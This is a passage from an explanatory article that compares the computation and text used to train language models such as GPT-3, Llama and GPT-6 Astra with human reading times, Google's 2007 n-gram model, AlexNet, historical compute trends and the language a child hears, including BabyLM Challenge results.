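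During Llama's training, each H100 averaged about 400 trillion operations a second, 400,000 times as fast as the imagined machine. Meta used up to 16,384 of them. That many chips are 6.6 billion times as fast as the machine and would do its 1.2 billion years of work in 67 days. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours, which is 78 days on 16,384 chips. Interruptions and attention, both covered in the previous section, account for most of the difference.

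The same calculation applies to GPT-6 Astra. Axios places the model's chips at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of these chips are 100 billion times as fast as the imagined machine, so they do its 30 billion years of work in the 109 days given in the previous section. The length of the model's longest chain is unknown because OpenAI has not published the number of layers or the size of the batches.

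Getting thousands of chips to share one calculation is difficult. For most of the run, Meta organised its 16,384 chips into 128 groups of 128, with each group working through the entire model. It divided the work in three ways:

- The 128 groups read different text. In each update, every group took 16 stretches of 8,192 tokens, worked out corrections from them, and then combined its corrections with those of the other groups.
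- Inside a group, the layers were spread over 16 sets of chips, with about eight layers to a set. Each set passed its results to the next.
- Each set had eight chips in a single server, which shared the arithmetic of every layer between them.

For the longest texts, of 131,072 tokens, Meta also cut each text into sections and gave them to different chips.

Spreading the layers over several sets of chips makes room for a large model but doesn't shorten the chain of steps, because the second set can't start on a piece of text until the first has finished with it. To keep the chips busy, the first set starts the next piece as soon as it passes one on, as on an assembly line. The later sets still have to wait at the start, and the earlier sets at the end. In the simplest arrangement, with 16 sets and 16 pieces of text, each set would wait 15 units of time for every 16 it worked. Meta reduced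 the waiting by giving each set several short runs of layers from different parts of the model, so that work reached the last set sooner.

All the groups must combine their corrections before the next update, so they have to wait for the slowest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that one slow chip could delay thousands of others, and that a single failure could force the whole job to restart. When all the chips paused or resumed together, the data centre's power use could swing by tens of megawatts.

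Adding chips therefore brings diminishing returns. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips and kept the batch at 16 million tokens, each chip processed half as much text per update, and its average speed fell from 430 to 400 trillion operations a second. Doubling the chips made the run 1.86 times as fast. The loss is small at this size, but it grows as each chip's share of the batch shrinks.

### What the transformer changed

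All of this depends on the model processing many tokens at once. According to Sanderson and Sun, most language models before 2017 processed text one word at a time. That year a team at Google introduced the transformer, which processes a whole stretch of text together. GPT-3, Llama and nearly every other large language model since then have used this design.

The older models, called recurrent networks, kept a running summary of the text as a list of numbers and revised it after every word. To process the thousandth word, the network needed the summary from the 999th. With several layers, each layer had to wait both for the layer below and for its own result on the previous word. A recurrent network with Llama's 126 layers, reading a stretch of 8,192 tokens, would have a chain of

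8,191 + 126 = 8,317 layer steps

in each direction. A transformer has 126, however long the stretch. The recurrent chain is 66 times as long, and at each point along it there is far less work to share out between chips.

A transformer doesn't have to wait for a running summary of the earlier text. In each layer, attention lets every token draw directly on the tokens before it, and the computer can do this for all 8,192 positions together. In training, the model can predict the 500th token before it has predicted the 499th, because the program can give it the true first 499 tokens from the text. The program only has to block each position from seeing later tokens, since otherwise the model could copy the answer.

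Attention does more arithmetic on long texts than a recurrent network would, so a transformer can take longer on the imagined machine, which does a billion operations a second. On GPUs in a data centre, the transformer can still finish months earlier, because the extra operations take little time compared with the waiting in a recurrent network, where each step must finish before the next can start.

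The advantage disappears when the model writes. Each new token depends on the one just chosen, so the model has to go through all its layers for every token. A model with 126 layers that writes an answer of 10,000 tokens makes 1.26 million passes through a layer, one after another. Training on an existing text of the same length takes 252 passes. This matters more now that developers put more computation into reinforcement learning, in which the model writes the text it learns from. Developers can keep the chips busy by having the model write thousands of answers at once, but they still have to wait for the long ones to finish. Two runs with the same number of operations can therefore take quite different amounts of time, depending on how much of the text the model had to write.

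### Why the runs last for months

With enough chips, the chain in Llama's training would have allowed a run much shorter than 78 days. But companies have mostly used larger data centres to train larger models rather than to finish training sooner. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, even as the chips became faster and more numerous.

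There is also a point at which a longer run stops being worthwhile. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it starts earlier, it has more time for training, but it commits itself to older chips and older methods. Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, and that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result about 3-fold a year. Together these make a 4.05-fold improvement for each year the company waits. A run of T years then achieves an amount proportional to

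T × 4.05^(−T),

which is largest when T = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is Epoch AI's central estimate, with a 90% range from 6.1 to 14.2 months. It assumes smooth progress, and that a company can't switch to the better methods halfway through.

If training times keep growing at the present rate, they will reach this limit around May 2027, though the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, companies will have to make up the difference with faster chips or with more chips working at once. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI's suppliers plan to bring 400,000 GPUs online for the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Training one model on all of them would require batches large enough to keep every chip in use.

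## How long a person would take to read the training text

The reading time depends on the number of words, the reading speed and the hours spent reading each day. Sanderson and Sun estimate that reading GPT-3's training text without a break would take over 2,600 years, but they don't mention a word count or a reading speed.

GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens in training. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 225 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, a common round figure, gets through 131 million words in a year without sleep. The reading would therefore take

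225 billion ÷ 131 million ≈ 1,700 years,

about a third less than the published figure.

### Where 2,600 years could come from

To read 225 billion words in 2,600 years, or 1.37 billion minutes, a person would have to read 165 words a minute, which is slow. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults reading silently in English average 238 words a minute for non-fiction, with most reading between 175 and 300. They read fiction a little faster, at 260, because its words are shorter.

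A larger word count is a more likely explanation. Brown and colleagues collected 499 billion tokens for GPT-3, far more than the model processed. Training left out much of the collection and repeated other parts, so it covered only about 240 billion distinct tokens.

| Text counted for GPT-3 | Words | Years at 250 words a minute | Speed needed to take 2,600 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct text the model saw | 180 billion | 1,370 | 132 |
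| All text processed, including repeats | 225 billion | 1,710 | 165 |
| The same, taking each token as a word | 300 billion | 2,280 | 219 |
| Whole collection, at 0.7 words per token | 349 billion | 2,660 | 255 |
| Whole collection, at 0.75 words per token | 374 billion | 2,850 | 274 |
| Whole collection, taking each token as a word | 499 billion | 3,800 | 365 |

Counting the whole collection at 0.7 words per token gives the closest match, and that ratio is reasonable for web pages. But assuming a slightly slow reader and counting each token as a word would match nearly as well, so the match doesn't prove how Sanderson and Sun got their number. If they did use the whole collection, their total includes about 260 billion tokens that GPT-3 was not trained on.

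The number of hours spent reading each day affects the total more than reading speed or the number of words per token. At Brysbaert's 238 words a minute, the 225 billion words would take 1,800 years to read day and night, or 5,400 years at eight hours a day with no days off. Going from the slow end of Brysbaert's range to the fast end reduces the non-stop figure from 2,400 years to 1,400, and going from 0.71 to 0.8 words per token, the range of the usual estimates, changes it by only 13%.

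### Two other versions

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, estimates in his letter *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models* that a person would need "dozens of lifetimes" of doing nothing but reading to get through GPT-3's training text. He assumes about 500 billion words and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Ng doesn't give a total in years, but his figures work out to about 3,800 years, or 48 lifetimes of 80 years.

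Ng's 500 billion words are almost certainly the 499 billion tokens in the collection. Counting the whole collection makes the estimated reading time 1.66 times as long, and treating tokens as words makes it another 1.33 times as long. Together, these account for the entire difference between 1,700 and 3,800 years.

David Poole and Alan Mackworth, who wrote a textbook on artificial intelligence, turned the comparison into a multiple-choice question in artint.info's *Large Language Models*, a set of slides. They ask how long someone who reads a 400-page book each day would take to read as much as GPT-3 was trained on. The options are 2, 20, 200 and 2,000 years, and the answer is 2,000. They explain that at a book a week, a person reads 180 million words in about 30 years, which is roughly a gigabyte of text. They list 570 gigabytes for GPT-3, so a book a day would take

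570 × 30 ÷ 7 ≈ 2,440 years,

and 2,000 is the nearest option.

This is fairly close to 1,700 years, but only because two large differences nearly cancel. Each of these books has about 115,000 words, which takes 7.7 hours at 250 words a minute, so Poole and Mackworth's reader reads for about a third as long each day as Sanderson and Sun's. Their reader also has less than half as much to read, because the 570 gigabytes come to 103 billion words rather than 225 billion.

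That word count is probably too low. Brown and colleagues equate the 570 gigabytes with about 400 billion tokens. That would be 1.4 characters per token, but English averages about four. They describe the text before filtering as compressed, so the 570 gigabytes is probably a compressed size too. At four characters per token, the text would fill 1,600 gigabytes, and a person reading a book a day would need nearly 7,000 years to read it.

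### Training sets since GPT-3

GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on less text than a simpler language model that Google trained on 2 trillion tokens in 2007. Many recent training sets are far larger than either, and several developers published the size of theirs in 2026.

According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, Microsoft pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 3.55 trillion in a stage called midtraining. The American company Reflection used 23.8 trillion for its first model, described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion, both for Korean models. All four models used fewer than the 36 trillion that *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives for Qwen3, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in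 2025.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Years at 250 words a minute, day and night | Years at 238 words a minute, eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.3 trillion | 1,700 | 5,400 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 89,000 | 280,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 205,000 | 647,000 |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 8.2 trillion | 47,000 | 147,000 |
| Motif 3 (2026) | 12.5 trillion | 71,000 | 225,000 |
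| Beam (2026) | 23.8 trillion | 136,000 | 428,000 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | 30 trillion | 171,000 | 539,000 |

The table uses 0.75 words per token throughout. At that rate, Microsoft's pretraining text has as many words as 250 million books of 90,000 words each. Educating Silicon, a blog that adds up the world's text, estimates that people have published only about 180 million different books.

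Reading times have grown more slowly than the machine times in the previous section. Llama 3.1 405B used 52 times as much training text as GPT-3 but took 120 times as much computation to train, because it also has more parameters. Reading time doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it is the same for a large model and a small one trained on the same text.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that people have written enough usable public text for about 300 trillion tokens of training. Reading that many tokens without a break would take a person 1.7 million years. Their 90% range is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, or 570,000 to 5.7 million years of reading.

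Much of that time would be spent rereading. Developers can train on the same text several times with little loss, and Villalobos and colleagues count the extra passes in the stock. They say allowing for repetition multiplied their estimate by two to five. Without it, the stock would be 60 to 150 trillion tokens, which would take 340,000 to 860,000 years to read once. Educating Silicon similarly guesses that all good-quality web text comes to 60 to 160 trillion tokens, though the blog calls its reasoning "extremely crude".

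Neither figure includes private writing, of which there is much more. Educating Silicon estimates that companies store about 1,400 trillion words of email and instant messages, which would take a person more than ten million years to read. Villalobos and colleagues exclude these messages because using them would raise legal problems and because they are spread across many competing companies.

The size of the stock also depends on how good the text has to be. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. It handled the non-English pages separately. The rest held 111 trillion tokens, which a person would need 630,000 years to read. Removing near-duplicates left 53 trillion tokens, and two rounds of quality filtering reduced that to 9.7 trillion, which would take 56,000 years to read. Reflection didn't start with the whole web, so 9.7 trillion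 isn't an estimate of all the good English text on it. A less demanding developer could have kept several times as much from the same pages.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated an 80% chance that language models would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are 12% of their central estimate of that stock, so the training sets whose sizes have been published are still well short of it. A leading company could have trained on more text without publishing the amount.

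### What the reader would be reading

A person would take 136,000 years to read Beam's training text, and would often be rereading. Its 23.8 trillion tokens come from a collection of 13.7 trillion, which Reflection used 1.73 times on average. Reading the collection once would take 78,000 years. Reflection used the code in it 2.3 times on average, but used only about 70% of the multilingual web pages.

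The collections themselves can contain duplicate text. FineWeb, a public collection of English web pages, has 15 trillion tokens, but Educating Silicon reports that removing every duplicate would shrink it by about 75%. The FineWeb team left many duplicates in because models trained on the version without duplicates did worse.

Code makes the years even harder to interpret. It accounts for 35% of Beam's training text and more than half of MAI-Thinking-1's. Educating Silicon estimates about ten tokens per line of code, so under the usual conversion a line counts as 7.5 words and the person reads 33 lines a minute. Few programmers could follow unfamiliar code at that pace. At ten lines a minute, Beam's code alone would take 160,000 years, longer than the table gives for all of Beam's training text.

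The conversion from tokens to words also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Some of Motif 3's tokens span several words, so its tokenizer needs fewer tokens for a given text. *Motif 3* estimates from a sample that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compares. The estimated reading time for the same text would then rise from 71,000 years to at least 86,000. The ratio of 0.75 and Brysbaert's reading speeds are rough approximations for a multilingual collection such as Qwen3's, because they describe English.

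Developers generate some training text with other language models. SK Telecom did this for part of the text used to train A.X K2. Developers can generate as much as their chips allow, so a training set could eventually exceed the stock of human writing. By contrast, The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* quotes Microsoft as saying that it used no text generated by language models to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to remove any it had collected by accident.

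### Reading and remembering

The number of years measures how much text a model has processed, not how much it has learned. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on factual questions without letting it look anything up. The questions in one set, Natural Questions, tend to be about fine details from Wikipedia. GPT-3 had gone through Wikipedia 3.4 times in training, but it answered only 14.6% correctly without sample questions, and 29.9% with several sample questions and answers in its prompt. The samples gave it no new facts about the questions that followed, so it probably got some of them wrong earlier because it gave the wrong kind of answer.

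GPT-3 did much better on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. It answered 64.3% correctly without sample questions and answers in its prompt, and 71.2% with them. Brown and colleagues gave the same test to their seven smaller models. All eight models had processed the same amount of text, which would take a person 1,700 years to read, but the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

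## Earlier machine learning by the same measures: Google's 2007 language model and AlexNet

The same arithmetic works for earlier machine learning systems. By one measure, the amount of training text, Google's 2007 language model was well ahead of GPT-3, even though writers often use numbers like these to argue that scale separates today's AI from earlier machine learning.

*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described models that Google built from up to 2 trillion tokens, almost seven times as many as GPT-3 processed. These tokens were whole words and punctuation marks, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 15,000 years to read them, compared with 1,700 for GPT-3's text. Google kept using the model until at least 2013, according to Educating Silicon.

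### Counting word sequences

Google built the model to improve its translations. To translate a French sentence, the system tried many possible English sentences and gave each one two scores. A translation model, built from texts available in both languages, scored how well the English matched the French. The language model scored how likely the sentence was in English. The system multiplied the two scores and chose the sentence with the highest product.

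Google's 2007 language model used counts of n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens, for n up to five. Suppose the entire training text is "a rose is a rose". The word "rose" occurs twice and "is" follows it once, so the model scores "is" after "rose" at 1/2. The word "a" also occurs twice, and "rose" follows it both times, so "rose" after "a" scores 1.

A sentence's score is the product of the scores for its words, so a single zero would make the whole sentence score zero. In the example, "rose" never follows "is", but the sequence is still possible. When a sequence is missing from the counts, the model drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies its score by a penalty. In a patent application with the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) give 0.4 as a possible penalty. Since "rose" makes up two of the five words in the text, its score after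 "is" would be 0.4 × 2/5 = 0.16. The model may have to shorten a five-word sequence four times before it finds one in the counts.

Brants and colleagues called this method Stupid Backoff. Its scores aren't true probabilities, because they don't add up to 1. After "is", the example gives 1 for "a", 0.16 for "rose" and 0.08 for "is", a total of 1.24. More careful methods correct this, but they take extra computation, and Google wanted a method it could run on trillions of tokens.

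Missing sequences are a serious problem even with a great deal of text. In *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation*, Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues built a five-word model from 126 billion tokens of web text and found 59.8 billion different five-word sequences, almost one for every two tokens. Jeff Dean, who worked on Google's model, reports in his slides, *A Behind-the-Scenes Tour*, that a version built from more than a trillion words had 45.6 billion five-word sequences, two-thirds of which had occurred only once. Counting longer sequences would have produced even more phrases that rarely recur.

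### Three hours or 140 years

For each token in the text, the program in the patent application adds one to the count for the sequence of each length that ends there. With sequences of up to five tokens, that makes five additions per token, or

5 × (2 × 10^12) = 10^13 additions

for the whole text. The billion-per-second machine would finish in under three hours, while training GPT-3 would take it 10 million years. Dean told Patel, in the interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that the team computed statistics and that "trained" wasn't really the word for it.

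Three hours is far too short for the real job, because most of the work was finding, sorting and storing the counts. Heafield and colleagues measured 5.4 days of processor time for their own model, using a program that sorted its data three times. Assuming a billion steps a second, that is about 3,700 steps per token.

Google's early system was much less efficient. Heafield and colleagues report that Google once needed 400 machines for two days to process 31 billion words with one of the more careful methods. At a billion steps a second per machine, that is 2.2 million steps per word. The machines certainly did less useful work than this, because the system copied data over the network unnecessarily. The table applies each rate to 2 trillion tokens.

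| What the estimate includes | Steps per token | Time for 2 trillion tokens on the billion-per-second machine | GPT-3's operations per token, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions to the counts only | 5 | 2.8 hours | 210 billion |
| All processor time, at the rate of Heafield and colleagues | 3,700 | 86 days | 280 million |
| All machine time, at the rate of Google's 400 machines | 2.2 million | 140 years | 470,000 |

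The first row is the fairest comparison because GPT-3's total also leaves out the work of fetching and moving numbers, but the gap is very large even in the last row.

### Five counts or 175 billion parameters

GPT-3 doesn't store unusually many numbers, either. It has 175 billion parameters, and Google's 2007 model had counts for up to 300 billion n-grams. But each new token changed only five of Google's counts, while GPT-3 uses all of its parameters on every token. That takes 1.05 trillion operations, about 2 × 10^11 times as many as Google's five.

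The gap is also large when the models are in use. The translation system compared many candidate sentences, so it needed between 100,000 and a million lookups to translate each sentence. At first the counts were on disk, and one sentence took 12 hours. Dean spent two or three months helping to compress the counts to fit into the memory of 200 machines, which cut the time to about a tenth of a second. At up to five steps per lookup, a million lookups take at most 5 million steps for a whole sentence, while GPT-3 needs 350 billion operations to produce one token.

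Brants and Xu (2009), in *Distributed Language Models*, found that translations improved by a nearly constant amount each time they doubled the n-gram model's training text, even at 2 trillion tokens. Dean's slides report a gain of about half a point per doubling on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how many phrases a translation shares with human ones. At that rate, going from 2 trillion tokens to the 36 trillion used for Qwen3 would have added about two points. An n-gram model cannot use a trillion operations on a token, so Google could only have made it bigger by giving it more text or longer sequences.

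### From AlexNet to GPT-3

AlexNet, a neural network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin. Its training used the same prediction and correction steps as GPT-3's, so the multiplier is again six. OpenAI counts 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs to process one image. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which gives

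1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 6 = 4.9 × 10^17 operations.

OpenAI's own total differs, at 4.7 × 10^17 operations, probably because it rounded the inputs before publishing them. As a check, OpenAI also estimated the total from the hardware. Two graphics cards ran for five to six days, and at a third of their peak speed they would have done 5.0 × 10^17 operations. The machine that does a billion operations per second would need about 15 years to do the same work.

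GPT-1's training took 1.8 × 10^19 operations, which would take 570 years at a billion operations per second. The total for GPT-2, from 2019, is harder to calculate because OpenAI didn't say how many times the model went through its training text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or about 10 billion tokens, so each pass took 9 × 10^19 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the full training took 1.9 × 10^21 operations, which implies about 21 passes.

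| System | Operations per token or image | Operations in training | Time on the billion-per-second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's n-gram model (2007), additions only | 5 | 10^13 | 2.8 hours |
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.5 billion | 4.7 × 10^17 | 15 years |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 700 million | 1.8 × 10^19 | 570 years |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 9 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 | 60,000 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.05 trillion | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 million years |

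In operations per example, AlexNet is closer to the GPT models than to Google's n-gram model, which was only five years older. AlexNet used more operations on each image than GPT-1 did on each token, though an image holds far more information than a token. So the large gap in this measure is between counting n-grams and running neural networks, and it existed before anyone had built a large neural language model.

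### OpenAI's "AI and Compute" and its corrections

The AlexNet figures come from OpenAI's May 2018 analysis, usually called "AI and Compute". OpenAI found that the computation in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes the original doubling time of 3.5 months, which OpenAI later changed to 3.4. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Most of the results it examined from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs.

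OpenAI later added older systems, going back to 1959, and found that the computation they used had doubled about every two years until 2012. That is close to the rate at which the number of transistors on a chip doubles, known as Moore's law. Over that period, researchers used more computation mainly because computers were getting better.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the original analysis with 123 systems instead of 15. Its dataset was an early version of Epoch AI's database. It also found a change of pace around 2010, but slower growth after that date than the original analysis had found.

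| Group of systems | Operations at start and end of the trend | Time on the billion-per-second machine | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2010 | 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 | 30 microseconds to 2 days | 21 months |
| Ordinary systems, 2010 to 2022 | 4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^22 | 5 days to 630,000 years | 6 months |
| Unusually large systems, late 2015 to 2022 | 4 × 10^21 to 8 × 10^23 | 130,000 to 25 million years | 10 months |

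The paper's summary gives 2 × 10^18 as the end point for ordinary systems, but this looks like a misprint. Doubling every six months for 12 years multiplies a total by 17 million, which fits the 2 × 10^22 in the paper's more detailed results.

Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI got a doubling time of 3.4 months because it fitted one trend to two groups of systems. AlexNet was an ordinary system for its time, while AlphaGo Zero belonged to a group of very large projects that companies began in late 2015, which started 100 to 1,000 times above the ordinary trend. This explanation is consistent with the 300,000-fold increase OpenAI found. Doubling every 5.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would give a 1,700-fold increase, and the jump to the larger group would raise that to between 170,000-fold and 1.7 million-fold.

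Sevilla and colleagues say they aren't confident in the division into two groups, though. They first picked out the large systems by intuition and then found a statistical threshold that matched their choice. The trend before 2010 is also based on only 19 systems.

Growth in the computation used by the largest training runs slowed after 2018. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, though it came two and a half years later. If computation had kept doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero until September 2026, the largest run would have used about 4 × 10^32 operations, more than 400,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had argued only that the trend might well continue in the short term, and had said that cost would eventually limit it.

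### What else changed

Total computation alone doesn't easily explain what the newer systems can do. By Lyzhov's figure, training AlphaGo Zero would have taken the machine doing a billion operations per second almost 7 million years, not far short of the 10 million for GPT-3, but AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple sums, often after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

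Part of the explanation is that a neural network learns how words are related. An n-gram model stores "a red rose" and "a crimson rose" as separate entries in a table, so a thousand examples of one add nothing to the count for the other. In a neural language model, training gives similar lists of numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, so what the model learns about "red" also affects its predictions for "crimson". This lets it handle phrases that never occurred in its training text.

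This idea is much older than the computers that made it useful. Dean wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with several processors at once, and expected 32 processors to be enough for impressive results. He told Patel that neural networks needed about a million times more computation before they worked on real problems. Scale mattered a great deal here, but only because the method could make use of it.

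The transformer later outperformed Seq2Seq, a translation network from 2014, with 61 times less training compute, according to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*. Transformers could also use much more context. Google's n-gram model predicted each word from the four before it, whereas GPT-3 could use up to 2,048 tokens. Counting sequences that long would be useless, because almost none would occur twice.

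The range of tasks widened more gradually. Google also used its n-gram models to suggest completions for what people typed, but in translation the model could only score sentences that another part of the system proposed. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on general text first, then trained it further for each task. It tested whether GPT-2 could do tasks without that extra training, and this became the normal way to use GPT-3. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, told Patel that n-gram models had never seemed likely to become artificial intelligence, but that early neural language models made next-word prediction look like "the best problem in the world".

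## A child's words and a brain's operations

Children learn to talk from far fewer words than any recent language model processes in training. But a four-year-old's brain may have received as much data through the eyes as a large model receives in training, or more. GPT-3's training took about as many operations as one human brain performs in ten years, though the estimate for the brain could easily be a hundred times too high or too low.

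### How many words a child hears

Researchers estimate how many words a child hears by recording some days at home and extrapolating. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, software counted the words that adults spoke around 84 two-year-olds. The average was 17,267 words a day, or 6.3 million a year, with a range of 1.5 to 12.6 million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech the child only overhears. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives an upper bound of about a million words a month and a lower bound, for children who hear little talk, of 100,000 a month.

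The common figure of 10 million words a year, or 100 million by age ten, is therefore a high estimate for a child. An adult reading day and night would read 100 million words in nine months.

| Child | Words by age ten | GPT-3's training text, as a multiple | A 30-trillion-token training text, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's lower bound | 12 million | 19,000 | 1.9 million |
| Average of the 84 two-year-olds | 63 million | 3,600 | 360,000 |
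| Round figure | 100 million | 2,250 | 225,000 |
| Frank's upper bound | 120 million | 1,900 | 190,000 |

Reading doesn't close the gap. Frank assumes a keen reader finishes two or three books a week, which brings the total to about 400 million words by age 20. GPT-3's training text is still 560 times as long, and a 30-trillion-token text is 56,000 times as long. Frank estimates the gap at between a thousandfold and a hundred-thousandfold, assuming that GPT-3's training text is 500 billion tokens, the size of the whole collection. Training sets have grown so much since 2023 that this range is now too low for the largest.

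Frank also points out that a child who has heard very little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. In 2023, language models trained on similar amounts of text could produce incoherent autocomplete at best.

### Training models on 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual contest, first held in 2023, to see how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train their models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers' first-year collection was 56% speech, mostly film subtitles and other transcripts. Only about 5% of the collection was speech addressed to children, because researchers have transcribed so little of it.

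Three main tests decided the 2023 results:

- BLiMP presents pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The model should give the correct one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.
- GLUE is a set of language tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.
- MSGS checks what kind of rule a model prefers. The model first learns to put "the big dog barked" in one group and "a dog barked" in another, and could be relying either on the adjective or on the word "the". A sentence like "a big dog barked" then shows which. The score is 1 for a model that always follows the grammatical rule and −1 for one that always follows the superficial one.

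For comparison, the organisers gave the same tests to Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words.

| Model | Words in training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, the winner | 100 million | 85% | 78% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| ELC-BERT, smaller track | 10 million | 80% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Organisers' best ordinary model | 100 million | 75% | 70% | 0.13 | 0.60 |
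| Llama 2 | 1.5 trillion | 84% | 84% | 0.26 | 0.71 |

ELC-BERT trained on 15,000 times less text than Llama 2 and still scored higher overall. Its lead came almost entirely from MSGS, which counted for a fifth of the total score. The two models scored about the same on grammar, and Llama 2 scored higher on GLUE. Llama 2 did the GLUE tasks from examples in its prompt, whereas the small models had extra training on each task. The organisers first tried prompting their own small models with the tasks, but these models often did no better than guessing.

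The contest showed that models can learn a lot of English grammar from 100 million words. Wilcox (2025) agrees, but adds that the models don't yet learn it by methods like a child's. Entrants in 2023 could train their models on the same text as often as they liked, whereas children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times.

The gap between grammar and knowledge appeared again the next year. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the best model came within 2.5 points of people on grammar but scored close to chance on EWoK, which tests basic knowledge about the world by having models tell plausible situations from implausible ones.

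For 2025 the BabyLM organisers limited training to about ten passes over the text, partly because entries that used more computation had done better in 2024. They also retrained the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, under the new limit. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with 100 million words of training text, GPT-BERT averaged 43.5 points across language tasks and measures of resemblance to human readers and learners, while the best new entry averaged 39.0. With 10 million words, the best new entry scored 42.3 and the best version of GPT-BERT scored 37.4.

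GPT-BERT still could not learn new tasks from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the parts of a network needed for this developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. GPT-BERT processed 1.6 billion, counting every pass over its training text.

The 2026 round kept the limits and added a track in which entrants divide 100 million words between English, Dutch and Chinese. It also dropped the separate tracks for learning from pictures and for learning by interaction with a larger model, which had both attracted few entries (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). No picture model had beaten the organisers' own, and no interactive model had beaten the text-only entries. The tests now include how well a model predicts people's reading times and the ages at which children learn particular words, according to an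 entrant's paper, *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that 18 teams entered a separate contest for Chinese that year. The two highest-ranked models were trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, as ELC-BERT was. The third-ranked model predicted the next word in the usual way.

The BabyLM text is still much richer than what a small child hears, since it includes encyclopaedia articles and novels. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) used only speech from the homes of 20 English-speaking families, recorded by cameras that the children wore. Models trained on one family's recordings, 142,000 tokens on average, chose the grammatical sentence about 55% of the time. A model of the same design trained on all 2.8 million tokens reached 67%, but its score on EWoK, which tests knowledge of the world, stayed at 50%, the same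 as guessing. Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of simple conversations written by GPT-4, and those models' knowledge of the world did improve with more text.

### What comes in through the eyes

A child gets a great deal of information from sources other than words. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that this is why language models can't match people. In the version quoted in *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day, and the optic nerve carries about a megabyte a second. That gives

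16,000 × 3,600 × 10^6 = 5.8 × 10^13 bytes,

which LeCun rounds up to 10^14. A large model's training text is also about 10^14 bytes, and a person would need 400,000 years to read it. LeCun concludes that we are "never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text".

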